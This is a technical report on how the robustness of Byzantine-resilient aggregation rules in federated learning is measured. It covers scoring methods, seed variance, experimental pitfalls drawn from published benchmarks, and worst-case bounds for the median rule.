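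The report should also state whether an adversarial node may send different messages to different recipients. A test that forbids this leaves out the behaviour behind the $n>3f$ limit. The number of gossip steps between gradient steps also matters. In Gaucher and colleagues' analysis, more steps let the attacker's bias accumulate, whereas *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) proves that, for its ranking task, resistance to corrupted votes improves exponentially with the number of iterations.

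Average accuracy can hide an attack on one node. Raynal and colleagues' "sandtrap" attack cancels what a victim learns from its neighbours while sending the other nodes harmless updates. In one run on the torus, the victim reached 15.4% accuracy and the others 62.1%, for an average of about 56%. Accuracy may also not reflect disagreement between nodes. In Gaucher and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, changes in training loss under the dissensus and spectral heterogeneity attacks did not always show up in test accuracy. An experimenter therefore needs to measure average accuracy, the accuracy of the worst honest node, and the distance between the honest nodes' models.

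## Turning attack runs into a robustness score

An attack run produces a curve of test accuracy over hundreds of rounds, and a full experiment includes a run for every combination of attack, number of attackers and random seed. To compare two aggregation rules, a researcher has to reduce each curve to a number and then combine the numbers across runs, and the method chosen for either step can change which rule looks better.

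### Measures for a single rule

Final accuracy is the share of test images the model labels correctly after the last round. It measures the model the operator would end up with, but it is a single reading, and accuracy swings up and down during the run. Peak accuracy is the highest reading at any point in the run.

Accuracy lost is the accuracy of a run without an attack minus the accuracy of the attacked run, so it depends on which rule the attack-free run uses. If each rule serves as its own reference, a rule that falls from 60% to 58% loses 2 points and one that falls from 90% to 80% loses 10, although the second model is still far better. A server that always outputs zero would lose nothing, because its model never changes. Comparing every rule with attack-free plain averaging avoids this problem, because the loss then includes any drop in accuracy that the rule causes even without an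 attack.

Theorems usually bound the training loss or the gradient norm (the length of the gradient), so these are the natural measures for checking them. The loss also reflects changes too small to alter any predicted label. But a gradient norm near zero shows only that training has nearly stopped, which can happen even when the model is useless.

The largest tolerated $f$, computed from several runs, is the highest number of adversarial workers at which accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 60 workers under the ALIE attack. The table shows accuracy without momentum, and the last two columns show the largest tolerated $f$ at two thresholds. DnC and ClippedClustering are newer rules that combine several techniques.

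| Aggregation rule | 10% adversarial | 15% adversarial | 20% adversarial | Tolerated share, 80% threshold | Tolerated share, 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.1% | 82.9% | 73.5% | 15% | 20% |
| ClippedClustering | 85.8% | 82.3% | 73.2% | 15% | 20% |
| DnC | 85.8% | 81.5% | 68.6% | 15% | 15% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 10% | 15% |
| Median | 69.4% | 46.0% | 27.9% | Below 10% | Below 10% |

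With 15% adversarial workers, the trimmed mean reached 79.98% accuracy, just missing the 80% threshold. With a 65% threshold, every rule except the median would tolerate 20% adversarial workers. The tolerated share depends on the threshold, so it is hard to interpret without the underlying accuracies.

Plain averaging does well in this table only because ALIE is the sole attack tested. Its tolerated share would be zero against an attack in which one adversarial worker sends a very long vector.

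### The lowest peak across the attack suite

The ByzFL library combines attacks by taking a minimum. If $A_a(t)$ is the test accuracy in round $t$ under attack $a$, the score for an attack suite $\mathcal A$ is

$$S=\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\ \max_t\ A_a(t).$$

The library finds the peak accuracy under each attack and keeps the lowest of these peaks. It does this separately for each number of adversarial workers and each degree of data heterogeneity, and displays the scores as a heatmap. González and colleagues chose the minimum because many rules do well against the attacks they were designed for and badly against others.

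An average would partly conceal such a weakness. The peak accuracies in this table are invented.

| Rule | Sign flipping | Label flipping | ALIE | IPM | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 94% | 93% | 38% | 80% | 38% |
| B | 84% | 82% | 78% | 72% | 79% | 72% |
| C | 90% | 88% | 62% | 68% | 77% | 62% |

The average ranks rule A first and C last. The minimum ranks B first and A last, because an attacker who knows that the server uses rule A will choose IPM. The average would be the right measure if each attack were equally likely, but that is an odd assumption to make about a deliberate attacker. Adding a near-duplicate of an attack already in the suite also changes the average, because that attack then counts twice, but it barely changes the minimum.

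But the minimum depends heavily on which attacks are in the suite. Without IPM, rule A would have the best score, 93%. With a fifth attack that cut rule B to 30%, B would probably fall from first place to last. An extra attack can lower a score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so a thorough tester will tend to report worse scores than a careless one. Scores from different suites are therefore not comparable in general, with one exception. If B scores 72% on a suite that contains every attack in A's suite, and A scores 60% on the smaller one, then B is also ahead on the larger suite, provided the rest of the set-up is the same.

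Taking the peak under each attack also hides any later drop in accuracy. If rule B reaches 72% under IPM by round 300 and then collapses to 10%, its score is still 72%. An attacker who behaved honestly for the first half of training and then destroyed the model would hardly affect the score.

Peak accuracy is a fair measure for an operator who saves the model at its best round. The operator needs clean labelled data to identify that round, and many servers in federated learning do not have it. A server with such data could also use it to screen the updates, which would be a different and probably stronger defence. Choosing the best round on the test images also makes the result slightly too optimistic. If a curve has levelled off and ten readings vary independently around it, the highest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. Experimenters can also report final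 accuracy without extra runs, since both numbers come from the same curve.

Random variation, by contrast, makes the minimum too low. If four attacks do equal harm and each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of the four will be on average about 3 points below the true accuracy. Averaging over seeds before taking the minimum reduces this error.

### One attack that decides the ranking

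In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) tested a method for losses whose curvature can grow with the length of the gradient. The server aggregates the workers' momentum vectors robustly and rescales the result to length 1, so the learning rate alone determines how far the model moves. They compared it with ordinary momentum training, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one.

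Twenty workers, three of them adversarial, trained a small network on MNIST images sorted by label, so each worker had only one or two digits. The server mixed each update with its nearest neighbours and then applied Krum, the geometric median or a coordinate-wise rule. The table gives the range of final accuracy across these three rules, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Bit flipping | Label flipping and mimic |
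|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 76.5–78.8% | All methods between 88% and 96% |
| Decaying learning rate | 81.8% | All methods between 88% and 96% |
| Rescaled steps | 86.0–86.1% | All methods between 88% and 96% |

The bit-flipping attack, in which each adversarial worker negates its gradient, did the most harm to every method, so a minimum over the three attacks would equal the bit-flipping result. If the suite had contained only label flipping and mimic, the new method would have had no clear advantage. The MNIST suite leaves out ALIE, which Bolatov and colleagues used in their other two tasks.

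Attack names can also be misleading. In the mimic attack described earlier, adversarial workers copy one honest worker. In the attack called mimic here, they behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the honest mean, which is closer to inner product manipulation.

### Variation between seeds

One of the results for the constant learning rate under bit flipping was 76.5% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points over three runs, so the best and worst runs differed by at least 20 points. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±29 points, so the 9.5-point gap between this result and the new method could be due to chance. The gap between the new method (86.0 ± 0.1) and the decaying learning rate (81.8 ± 0.3) is smaller but much better supported.

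Under label flipping and mimic, some standard deviations are 0.0 and many of the others are about 4.5. This would make sense if every run ended at either about 89% or about 98%. The mean would then be 92% if one run in three ended high and 95% if two in three did, with a standard deviation of 4.5 either way. Both pairs of mean and standard deviation appear in the results. A gap of nearly ten points would be expected if the model failed to learn one of the ten digits, which is plausible when so few workers hold each digit. If this explanation is right, no run was close to the 92% mean, and differences between methods under these attacks may depend on which seeds produced the higher result.

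Variation between runs seems to increase when a defence is close to failing. In the ALIE experiment by Li and colleagues, the bracketed figures after each accuracy, presumably standard deviations, rose for the median from 0.6 points at 10% adversarial workers to 3.1 at 15% and 10.7 at 20%. For the plain average, which still worked fairly well, they rose only from 0.2 to 0.9. Experimenters therefore need the most seeds near the largest $f$ that a rule tolerates. Three seeds per setting will often be too few there, though more than enough in easier settings.

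### Other measures, other rankings

Bolatov and colleagues also minimised the function $\lVert x\rVert^4$, reporting the gradient norm, and trained a small language model on Shakespeare, reporting perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely characters the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The table compares the two ordinary methods under bit flipping, using one result for each.

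| Measure | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy (higher is better) | 76.5% | 81.8% |
| Gradient norm (lower is better) | 0.000014 | 0.000085 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 11.7 | 12.3 |

The decaying learning rate did better on MNIST and worse on the other two tasks. The new method beat both here, with a gradient norm of about 0.000007 and a perplexity between 10.2 and 10.3.

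The difference in gradient norm is less impressive than it looks. The gradient of $\lVert x\rVert^4$ has length $4\lVert x\rVert^3$, so halving the gradient norm brings $x$ only about 21% closer to the minimum. Every method reduced the gradient norm from about 126 at the starting point to less than a millionth of that.

The paper's theorem bounds another measure, the smallest expected gradient norm over all rounds, which is the theoretical counterpart of peak accuracy. It does not guarantee that the last round will be as good, whereas the MNIST experiment measures final accuracy.

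### What broad comparisons found

No defence performed best in every setting of the large benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, testing every attack against every defence on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, or 2,040 settings in total. The table shows average accuracy over the eight attacks that alter messages. The first two columns also average over both algorithms and both data splits, and the last two cover FedSGD with heterogeneous data.

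| Defence | MNIST, all settings | CIFAR-10, all settings | MNIST, heterogeneous | CIFAR-10, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 88.3% | 69.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 66.1% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 55.0% | 51.7% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 52.3% | 61.0% |
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 47.0% | 51.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 39.8% | 56.1% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 45.5% | 43.9% |
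| Bucketing, then Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | 26.4% | 24.2% |

FLTrust had the highest average in five of the eight combinations of dataset, algorithm and data split, and DnC beat it in the other three. Unlike most of the other defences, FLTrust has the advantage of a small clean dataset on the server. The server computes its own update from this dataset and weights each worker's update by how closely it points in the same direction, ignoring any that point the opposite way. In the benchmark, the server's data came from the same distribution as the workers' data, which is the most favourable case for FLTrust.

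DnC needs no clean data. It finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards the updates that lie furthest along it. With heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data under FedSGD, it was barely better than plain averaging. Limiting the length of each update did much better, at 63.5%.

Six of the 17 defences, including Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, had lower average accuracy on MNIST than plain averaging. Plain averaging is not necessarily safer, because its 75% average in its best MNIST setting could hide severe failures under some attacks. A rule with 95% accuracy under six attacks and 10% under the other two would average 74%. Ranking the rules by their lowest accuracy across the eight attacks might well reverse the order.

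The ranking also depends on the attacker's goal. Krum was among the best defences against poisoned data, most of which carried backdoors. On MNIST, these attacks succeeded on 29% of the targeted images under Krum and 77% under plain averaging. To combine backdoor success with ordinary accuracy, Zhang and colleagues add two terms:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}}+1-\text{attack success rate}.$$

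The ideal value is 2, and the best defences, FLAME and MultiKrum, reached about 1.75. A sum of this kind can rank an unusable model above a usable one. A model whose accuracy falls from 97% to 10% scores 1.10 if the backdoor never works, while a model with unharmed accuracy scores 1.00 if the backdoor always works. Reporting the two terms separately avoids this problem.

Li and colleagues ran about 1,500 trials with Blades, comparing six rules under six attacks on three datasets. The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median were vulnerable to several attacks. The newer rules DnC, ClippedClustering and SignGuard were generally more robust, but each had weaknesses. SignGuard, for example, checks for unusual proportions of positive and negative entries, and it failed when the researchers modified the attack to keep those proportions normal.

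The damage each attack did depended heavily on the training algorithm. With one gradient per round on Fashion-MNIST, sign flipping did little harm to any rule, even with 30% of workers adversarial. When workers took 20 local steps per round, it disrupted four of the six rules at 15%, and DnC failed at 5%, or three of 60 workers. ALIE and Min-Max, by contrast, did less damage with local steps.

DnC's failure seems to conflict with the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which DnC averaged 97.6% on MNIST when workers took several local steps and held similar data. But the two tests used different datasets and different versions of the sign-flipping attack. Zhang and colleagues reverse the finished update. In Blades, the adversarial worker reverses the gradient at every local step, so each step moves its model in a direction that increases the loss, and it computes the next gradient from there.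 After 20 steps, its update may be very different from an honest update with the sign reversed.

Noise attacks also defeated four rules on Fashion-MNIST with only 10% of workers adversarial. Li and colleagues traced this to exploding gradients among the honest workers. Limiting gradient length and normalising activations made training stable again. The low scores were therefore partly due to an unstable network, and the same rules might have scored well with a more stable one.

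ClippedClustering lost little accuracy under most attacks when workers took local steps. However, plain averaging beat it under ALIE when 20% of workers were adversarial and the workers used momentum, reaching 85.9% accuracy to ClippedClustering's 83.1%. Three of the researchers had proposed ClippedClustering in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023). According to Li and colleagues, that study also found that the older rules fall short against sophisticated attacks. Zhang and colleagues criticise the study for leaving out data poisoning.

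## Experimental choices that distort the result

Apart from the attack and the aggregation rule, accuracy under attack depends on the dataset, how it is divided among the workers, the training algorithm and its settings. These choices can make a weak defence look strong. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and recorded six features of each paper's experiments. They named a pitfall for each feature and re-tested three defences to see how much the choices mattered.

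| Feature | Pitfall | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Using only MNIST, on which attacks do little harm | About 30% |
| Data split | Identically distributed data | About 50% |
| Training algorithm | FedSGD, which learns slowly | About 40% |
| Scale | No test with a large population of devices | 76% |
| Attack | Simple attacks such as noise or flipped labels | About 40% |
| Measure | No accuracy figures for individual workers | 96% |

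The paper's own list of the 50 works does not support two of these figures. Only six of them (12%) used MNIST alone. About 35 used MNIST in some form, which makes MNIST roughly 27% of all the dataset choices listed and may be where the 30% comes from. According to the list, only one paper evaluated workers individually, which would make the last figure 98%.

The frequencies reflect older practice, since the newest paper in the survey dates from 2023. Some of the papers could hardly have avoided the pitfalls. The original papers on Krum and the trimmed mean, both among the 50, appeared before ALIE and the optimised attacks existed.

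### Easy datasets

In the first re-test, Khan and colleagues trained models with the trimmed mean while 20% of the workers used Stat-Opt, the attack by Fang and colleagues. When workers took several local steps per round (FedAvg), accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Testing only on MNIST would have made the trimmed mean look safe.

The paper does not specify whether the 50% fall in accuracy is in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy. In a separate run on CIFAR-10 with another network, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 42.7%, which is 28 points or 40% of the original. This makes a relative fall more plausible, but not certain. The MNIST figure is also uncertain, because another passage gives a fall from 98% to 96%.

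Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task. On a harder dataset, honest updates are more spread out, so an adversarial update can deviate further and still be hard to detect.

However, training on MNIST is not robust to attack in every experiment. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, seven of the eight attacks that alter messages did more damage on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. ALIE lowered average accuracy across the defences from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST, but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. The benchmark used a different network for each dataset, and ALIE's formula set the attack strength too low for CIFAR-10. The harm therefore depends on the combination of dataset, network and attack, and choosing a harder dataset does not necessarily make the test harder.

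FedRecover is a method for rebuilding a clean model after an attack. The server stores every update from the original training run. During recovery, it collects fresh updates from the remaining workers in only some rounds and estimates the rest from its records. After an attack, the recovered model was 1 percentage point less accurate than the original on MNIST, 2.5 on Fashion-MNIST, 11 on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. Recovery was also incomplete on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 when there had been no attack, so at least part of the gap comes from errors in the estimates, which are larger on harder tasks.

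The scale of a simulation can also distort its result. FedRecover needs a long record of each worker's updates, but a phone in a large federation takes part in only a few rounds. FLDetector, the third defence in the re-tests, has the same problem. A simulation in which the same 100 workers report every round cannot reveal it. FedRecover's records also take up a lot of storage, about 200 gigabytes for 1,000 rounds even with only 100 workers and a small MNIST model. The large Stack Overflow test, by contrast, made plain averaging look safe against an attack that harms it in small federations.

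### Two ways to divide the same data

Most image datasets do not come divided among workers, so the experimenter has to divide them. Fang and colleagues split the workers into one group per class. With ten classes, an image of class $l$ goes to group $l$ with probability $b$ and to each of the other groups with probability $(1-b)/9$. They then divide each group's images at random among its workers. At $b=0.1$ the data are identically distributed across workers, and at $b=0.9$ about 90% of each worker's images belong to one class.

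The alternative is the Dirichlet split described earlier, in which a smaller α makes the workers' data differ more. Khan and colleagues compared the two methods on Fashion-MNIST, again using the trimmed mean with 20% of workers adversarial.

| Data split | No attack | Under Stat-Opt | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, $b=0.1$ | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Groups, $b=0.9$ | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
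| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% | 27 |

The Dirichlet split and the grouped split both produce what papers call heterogeneous data, but at the most unequal settings the attack did three times as much damage with the Dirichlet split. This difference can't be predicted from the runs without an attack, where the grouped split lowered accuracy slightly more.

In the grouped split, every worker has about nine others with nearly the same mix of classes, and all workers hold about the same number of images. In the Dirichlet split, workers differ in both respects, and Khan and colleagues argue that the honest updates are therefore more dispersed. The concentration of classes can't be the whole explanation, because every worker has mostly one class at $b=0.9$, while many workers have a more even mix at α = 0.1. The unequal sizes may also matter, because a worker with few images sends a less reliable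 update.

The two scales are not directly comparable, because the grouped split starts from identical distributions and the Dirichlet split from data that already differ. Khan and colleagues consider the Dirichlet split more realistic because workers in real federations hold different amounts of data and often lack some classes. They recommend datasets with a natural division where possible, such as FEMNIST, in which each worker holds one person's handwriting.

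An attack can look much less harmful when the workers' data are identically distributed. With FedSGD on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that the Min-Sum attack lowered average accuracy across the defences from 96.9% to 87.9% with identically distributed data, but from 93.7% to 26.0% with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5. Gaussian noise did less damage with the Dirichlet split than with identically distributed data, so the split can also change which attack appears most dangerous.

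### Slow training

The training algorithm had a large effect on how well the trimmed mean resisted attack. The original FedRecover experiments trained on MNIST with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and the Stat-Opt attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used FedAvg instead and reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds without the attack and 96% with it. They explain the difference by the longer time that slow training gives the attacker. An attacker that can shift the model a little in each round has 40 times as many opportunities to do so in 2,000 rounds as in 50.

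The number of rounds does not fully explain the difference. With one parameter and a loss of curvature $\mu$, a constant bias $G$ makes the model settle $G/\mu$ from the minimum. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by $1-\eta\mu$, the same factor that would apply to the distance to the minimum without an attack. A setting that speeds up learning therefore speeds up the damage equally. Extra rounds help the attacker only if the model has not yet settled, or if the shifts push a neural network into a region from which it cannot recover.

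Local steps also reduce the noise in a worker's update relative to the useful part. Over $k$ steps, the part that reflects the true gradient grows roughly in proportion to $k$, while independent batch noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt k$, so the relative noise is about five times smaller with 25 steps than with one. An attacker that has to stay within the spread of the honest updates then does less harm relative to the progress made in each round. The benefit is smaller when the workers' data are heterogeneous, because the resulting differences between their updates also grow with $k$.

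The results of Zhang and colleagues mostly agree. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, average accuracy under the Min-Sum attack was 50.6% with FedSGD and 71.3% when workers took several local steps. But local steps lowered accuracy under ALIE on identically distributed MNIST, from 88.7% to 53.1%, as they did under sign flipping in the Blades experiments. An experimenter cannot assume that the faster algorithm, with local steps, is safer against every attack, and has to test the one the operator intends to use.

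### Tuning one method and not the other

Tuning may also explain some of the difference between FedSGD and FedAvg. Khan and colleagues took the FedSGD settings from earlier papers on defences but chose the FedAvg settings carefully for high accuracy. Copied settings can be badly wrong. For Fashion-MNIST, the researchers could not reproduce FedRecover's published accuracy with the published learning rate and had to use one ten times as large.

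Attacks also change which learning rate is best. For example, if 20% of workers send the negated honest mean, plain averaging needs a learning rate 1.67 times as large to take the same step as it would without the attack. If an experimenter tunes a new defence under this attack but leaves plain averaging at the rate that was best without the attack, the defence will appear to give an improvement that plain averaging could also have achieved with a larger learning rate.

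A clipping level can be even harder to choose without an attack. Assume that all honest updates have length 1 and point in the same direction, and that the server shortens any update longer than $\tau$. Without attackers, $\tau=1$ and $\tau=10$ give identical training runs. If 20% of workers then send the longest permitted update in the opposite direction, the average is

$$0.8-0.2\,\tau ,$$

which is 0.6 at $\tau=1$ and −1.2 at $\tau=10$. The first level slows training, while the second reverses it. An experimenter who knew the attack would pick the first, but tuning on clean runs gives no reason to prefer it.

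In El Mhamdi and colleagues' experiments on Bulyan, whether Krum withstood the attack on MNIST depended only on the learning rate. They did not repeat the whole comparison with each rule at its own best learning rate, so their results don't show how much tuning changes the ranking of the rules.

Bolatov and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each configuration, including the baselines. A single shared rate would have put at least one method at a disadvantage because the best rates differed considerably. The two methods with a decaying rate usually needed an initial value between 0.1 and 1, while ordinary momentum training with a constant rate needed a smaller one to remain stable.

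Tuning the learning rate separately for each attack is fair to the methods, but it uses knowledge that a real server would not have. When minimising $\lVert x\rVert^4$, Bolatov and colleagues tried several learning rates for 1,000 rounds in each configuration, which specified the attack, and kept the rate with the smallest final gradient. A stricter test would choose the settings on clean runs or under some attacks, and measure the result under others.

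Researchers running a large benchmark cannot easily tune every defence for every setting. Zhang and colleagues could not run the FoolsGold defence on CIFAR-10, and attributed this to settings that do not adapt to the task. A low score in such a benchmark may mean that the method is weak or that its settings were wrong. The distinction may not matter much to an operator who is also unable to tune the defence.

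Some experiments omit a simpler procedure as a baseline. After an attack, a server could discard the model and retrain with only the honest workers. Khan and colleagues compared this retraining with FedRecover, giving both the same number of fresh updates. With enough updates for 40 full rounds, retraining reached about 80% accuracy and FedRecover about 76%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with FedAvg, both methods recovered completely, so FedRecover's extra storage and computation brought no benefit.

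### Harm that overall accuracy hides

Overall accuracy counts every test image equally, so workers with many images and common classes dominate it. For example, Khan and colleagues evaluated the FEMNIST model whose overall accuracy Stat-Opt had reduced to 66% on each worker's own data, and most workers had accuracies below 66%. Without the attack, the workers' accuracies varied considerably but clustered around the overall accuracy.

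The experiments on individual classes used CIFAR-10 in its usual balanced form and in an unbalanced form that keeps all 5,000 training images of class 0 but only 500 of each other class. The table shows accuracy with the trimmed mean.

| Data | Measure | No attack | Under Stat-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Overall | 70.8% | 42.7% |
| Balanced | Class 0 | 75.8% | 17.3% |
| Unbalanced | Overall | 68% | 48% |
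| Unbalanced | Average of the ten classes | 52% | 27% |
| Unbalanced | Class 0 | 86.2% | 64.3% |

The attack seems to harm the unbalanced version less than the balanced one when measured by overall accuracy (48% compared with 42.7%), but more when measured by the average accuracy of the ten classes. That average falls to 27% in the unbalanced version, or about 23% without class 0. The two measures can differ only because the test images were also unbalanced, with class 0 apparently making up about half of them.

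Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class even when the data are balanced. In the balanced version, class 0 lost 58 points, about twice the overall loss. An attack that damaged only one class in a balanced ten-class dataset could lower overall accuracy by at most ten points, even if the model misclassified every example of that class.

Per-class figures can also help explain odd results. For instance, accuracy for each digit would show whether some of the MNIST models trained by Bolatov and colleagues really failed to learn one digit.

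### Simple tests beside a proof

Recent papers still differ widely in how they test. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used only three simple attacks, in which adversarial workers sent Gaussian noise, −5 times their own gradient, or their gradient with the first ten entries multiplied by −10. The paper calls the second attack omniscient, but it requires no knowledge of the other workers.

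Wang and colleagues fit a classifier in which only a few input features matter for each class, and the server combines gradients with the median or the trimmed mean. For the trimmed mean, they prove a limit on the error that holds whatever a minority of the workers send. If the proof already covers every attack, the experiments do not have to find the worst one. They can check that the program works, that the error is acceptable at realistic data sizes, and that the unprotected method fails.

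One well-designed test used positions from the board game Connect-4. With two of ten workers adversarial, plain averaging reached 26.8% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for the model before any communication. The trimmed mean and the median both reached 75.1%, slightly above the 74.5% for a model trained on all the data in one place. Wang and colleagues describe these results, averaged over 20 repetitions, as evidence from one dataset and one kind of attack, not "a replacement for the theoretical guarantee".

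This defence of simple tests works only where the proof applies. The theorem requires identically distributed data and a large enough sample on each worker. The required sample size grows with $K^{12}s^4$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $s$ is the number of features that matter for each class. The simulations of attacks on artificial data used $K = 4$ and $s = 5$, so this factor alone exceeds ten billion, while all the workers together had 30,000 examples. Unless the theorem's unspecified constant is extremely small, the guarantee does not cover these runs. The runs show that the method can work with far less data than the proof requires, but only against the attacks tested.

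Simple attacks also don't test the extra error that the theorem allows, which grows with the share of adversarial workers and shrinks as each worker's sample grows. To see whether this error occurs, an experimenter would need an attack that stays within the spread of the honest gradients, as ALIE does.

Bolatov and colleagues, also in 2026, avoided more of the pitfalls. They used highly unequal data, tuned their baselines and included a small language model with about 400,000 parameters, whereas the survey had found almost only image datasets. But they set the ALIE attack to a fixed strength and reported no results for individual workers or classes. Touat and colleagues went further that year by tuning their attacks. These papers are too few to establish whether practice has improved overall, but they show that the pitfalls Khan's team identified still occur.

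## What surviving an attack suite says about the worst case

Even an experiment that avoids all these pitfalls covers only the attacks that somebody ran. Let $\mathcal B$ be the set of all behaviours that the threat model allows, let $\mathcal A$ be the attack suite, and let $D(b)$ be the damage that behaviour $b$ does, such as the accuracy lost. The suite is a part of $\mathcal B$, so

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal A} D(a)\ \le\ \sup_{b\in\mathcal B} D(b).$$

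The damage done by the worst attack in the suite is only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, which may be infinite. Suppose the designers of a scheme claim that 4 adversarial workers among 20 can never lower its accuracy by more than 5 points. A single attack that lowers accuracy by 12 points refutes the claim. If the worst attack in the suite lowers it by 3 points, the claim may be true or false, because the worst-case loss could be 4 points or 80.

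An attack refutes a claim only if it satisfies the claim's assumptions and does damage larger than the variation between random seeds. ALIE, which hides a constant shift within the spread of the honest updates, refuted the practical claim that Krum protects the training of neural networks, but not the theorem on Krum, because the theorem assumes less noise than those networks had.

An attack suite cannot prove which of two defences has the better worst case either, because it gives only a lower bound on the damage each can suffer. To show that defence A is better than defence B, a researcher needs an upper bound on the damage to A, which only a proof can supply, and one attack that damages B by more than that bound.

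### The robustness constant

The usual upper bound concerns the error of an aggregation rule in one round. *Fixing by Mixing* defines a rule $F$ as robust with constant $\kappa$ if, for any $n$ vectors and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(v_1,\dots,v_n)-\bar v_S\rVert^2\ \le\ \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert v_i-\bar v_S\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar v_S$ is the mean of the vectors in $S$. The set $S$ stands for the honest workers. The server does not know who they are, so the inequality has to hold for every possible choice. The sum on the right, divided by $n-f$, is the variance of the honest updates. A constant of 2 means that the squared error never exceeds twice this variance, whatever the other $f$ workers send.

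No rule can have a constant below $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose that $n-f$ workers send 0 and $f$ workers send 1. If the workers that sent 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule has to return exactly 0. But the honest group might instead consist of the $f$ workers that sent 1 and $n-2f$ of those that sent 0. Its mean is then $f/(n-f)$ and its variance is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. The rule receives the same numbers and still returns 0, so

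$$\kappa\ \ge\ \frac{f^2/(n-f)^2}{f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2}\ =\ \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

This limit is 0.125 when 10 of 100 workers are adversarial, and 2 when 2 of 5 are. *Fixing by Mixing* also proves upper bounds for the common rules. For the coordinate-wise median, the bound is $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$, which is 36 when 2 of 5 workers are adversarial.

### An exact worst case with five workers

With only five workers, we can find the worst case by hand and compare it with what standard attacks achieve. The calculation below is original to this report. As in the earlier IPM example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of about 0.027. The other two workers are adversarial and attack the median.

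| Attack | Value sent | Median | Error | Squared error ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPM, ε = 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| ALIE, z = 0.84 | −0.037 | −0.037 | 0.137 | 0.71 |
| Worst case | −0.1 or lower | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

ALIE's original formula gives a strength of 0.84 for these numbers of workers. It is applied here with the standard deviation of the three honest values, calculated by dividing by three. In this table, ALIE subtracts the shift, but adding it would give the same error.

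No attack can cause an error above 0.2. The median can fall below −0.1 only if at least three of the five values do, and there are only two attackers. The same reasoning rules out a median above 0.3. With only the first two attacks in the suite, the largest measured error would be 0.137, about two-thirds of the true maximum. IPM would have reached the maximum at a higher strength.

The result also depends on the honest values. If they are 0, 1 and 1, two attackers that send 0 bring the median to 0, while the honest mean is 2/3. The squared error is 4/9 and the variance is 2/9, so the ratio is 2, which is the lower limit for any rule.

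No other honest values give a higher ratio. The median always lies within the honest range, so its error is at most the distance $t$ from the honest mean to the furthest honest value. The deviations of the other two honest values must sum to $t$ in the opposite direction, so their squares sum to at least $t^2/2$. The variance is then at least $(t^2+t^2/2)/3=t^2/2$, so $t^2$ is at most twice the variance. The coordinate-wise median treats each entry separately, so the result also holds for vectors of any length. The smallest valid constant for the median is therefore 2, and the published bound of 36 is 18 times larger than necessary. By the same argument, the smallest constant is $f$ whenever $n=2f+1$.

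A simulation varies only what the attackers send. The honest updates come from the data and the current model, so the experimenter cannot set them to 0, 1 and 1. Even trying every possible attack on the first set of honest values would have given a maximum ratio of 1.5, not 2. Conversely, the constant may be too pessimistic for a dataset whose honest updates never take such an unfavourable form.

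### Why nobody can check every attack on a real model

For the median and the trimmed mean, the exact maximum error in one round is easy to compute, even with a million parameters. For each parameter, adversarial workers cause the largest error by sending values either below or above all the honest ones, so a program only has to compare two cases. Finding the combination of high and low values that damages the model most is much harder, because it could mean trying all $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations.

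Krum and other rules that compare whole vectors cannot be analyzed one entry at a time. With ten candidate values for each entry and a model of only 1,000 parameters, a single attacker has $10^{1000}$ vectors to choose from. Over 100 training rounds, the number of possible sequences of vectors rises to $10^{100{,}000}$, before counting attackers that react to what they see. Bareilles and colleagues point out that the size and nonlinearity of neural networks allow a vast number of attack strategies.

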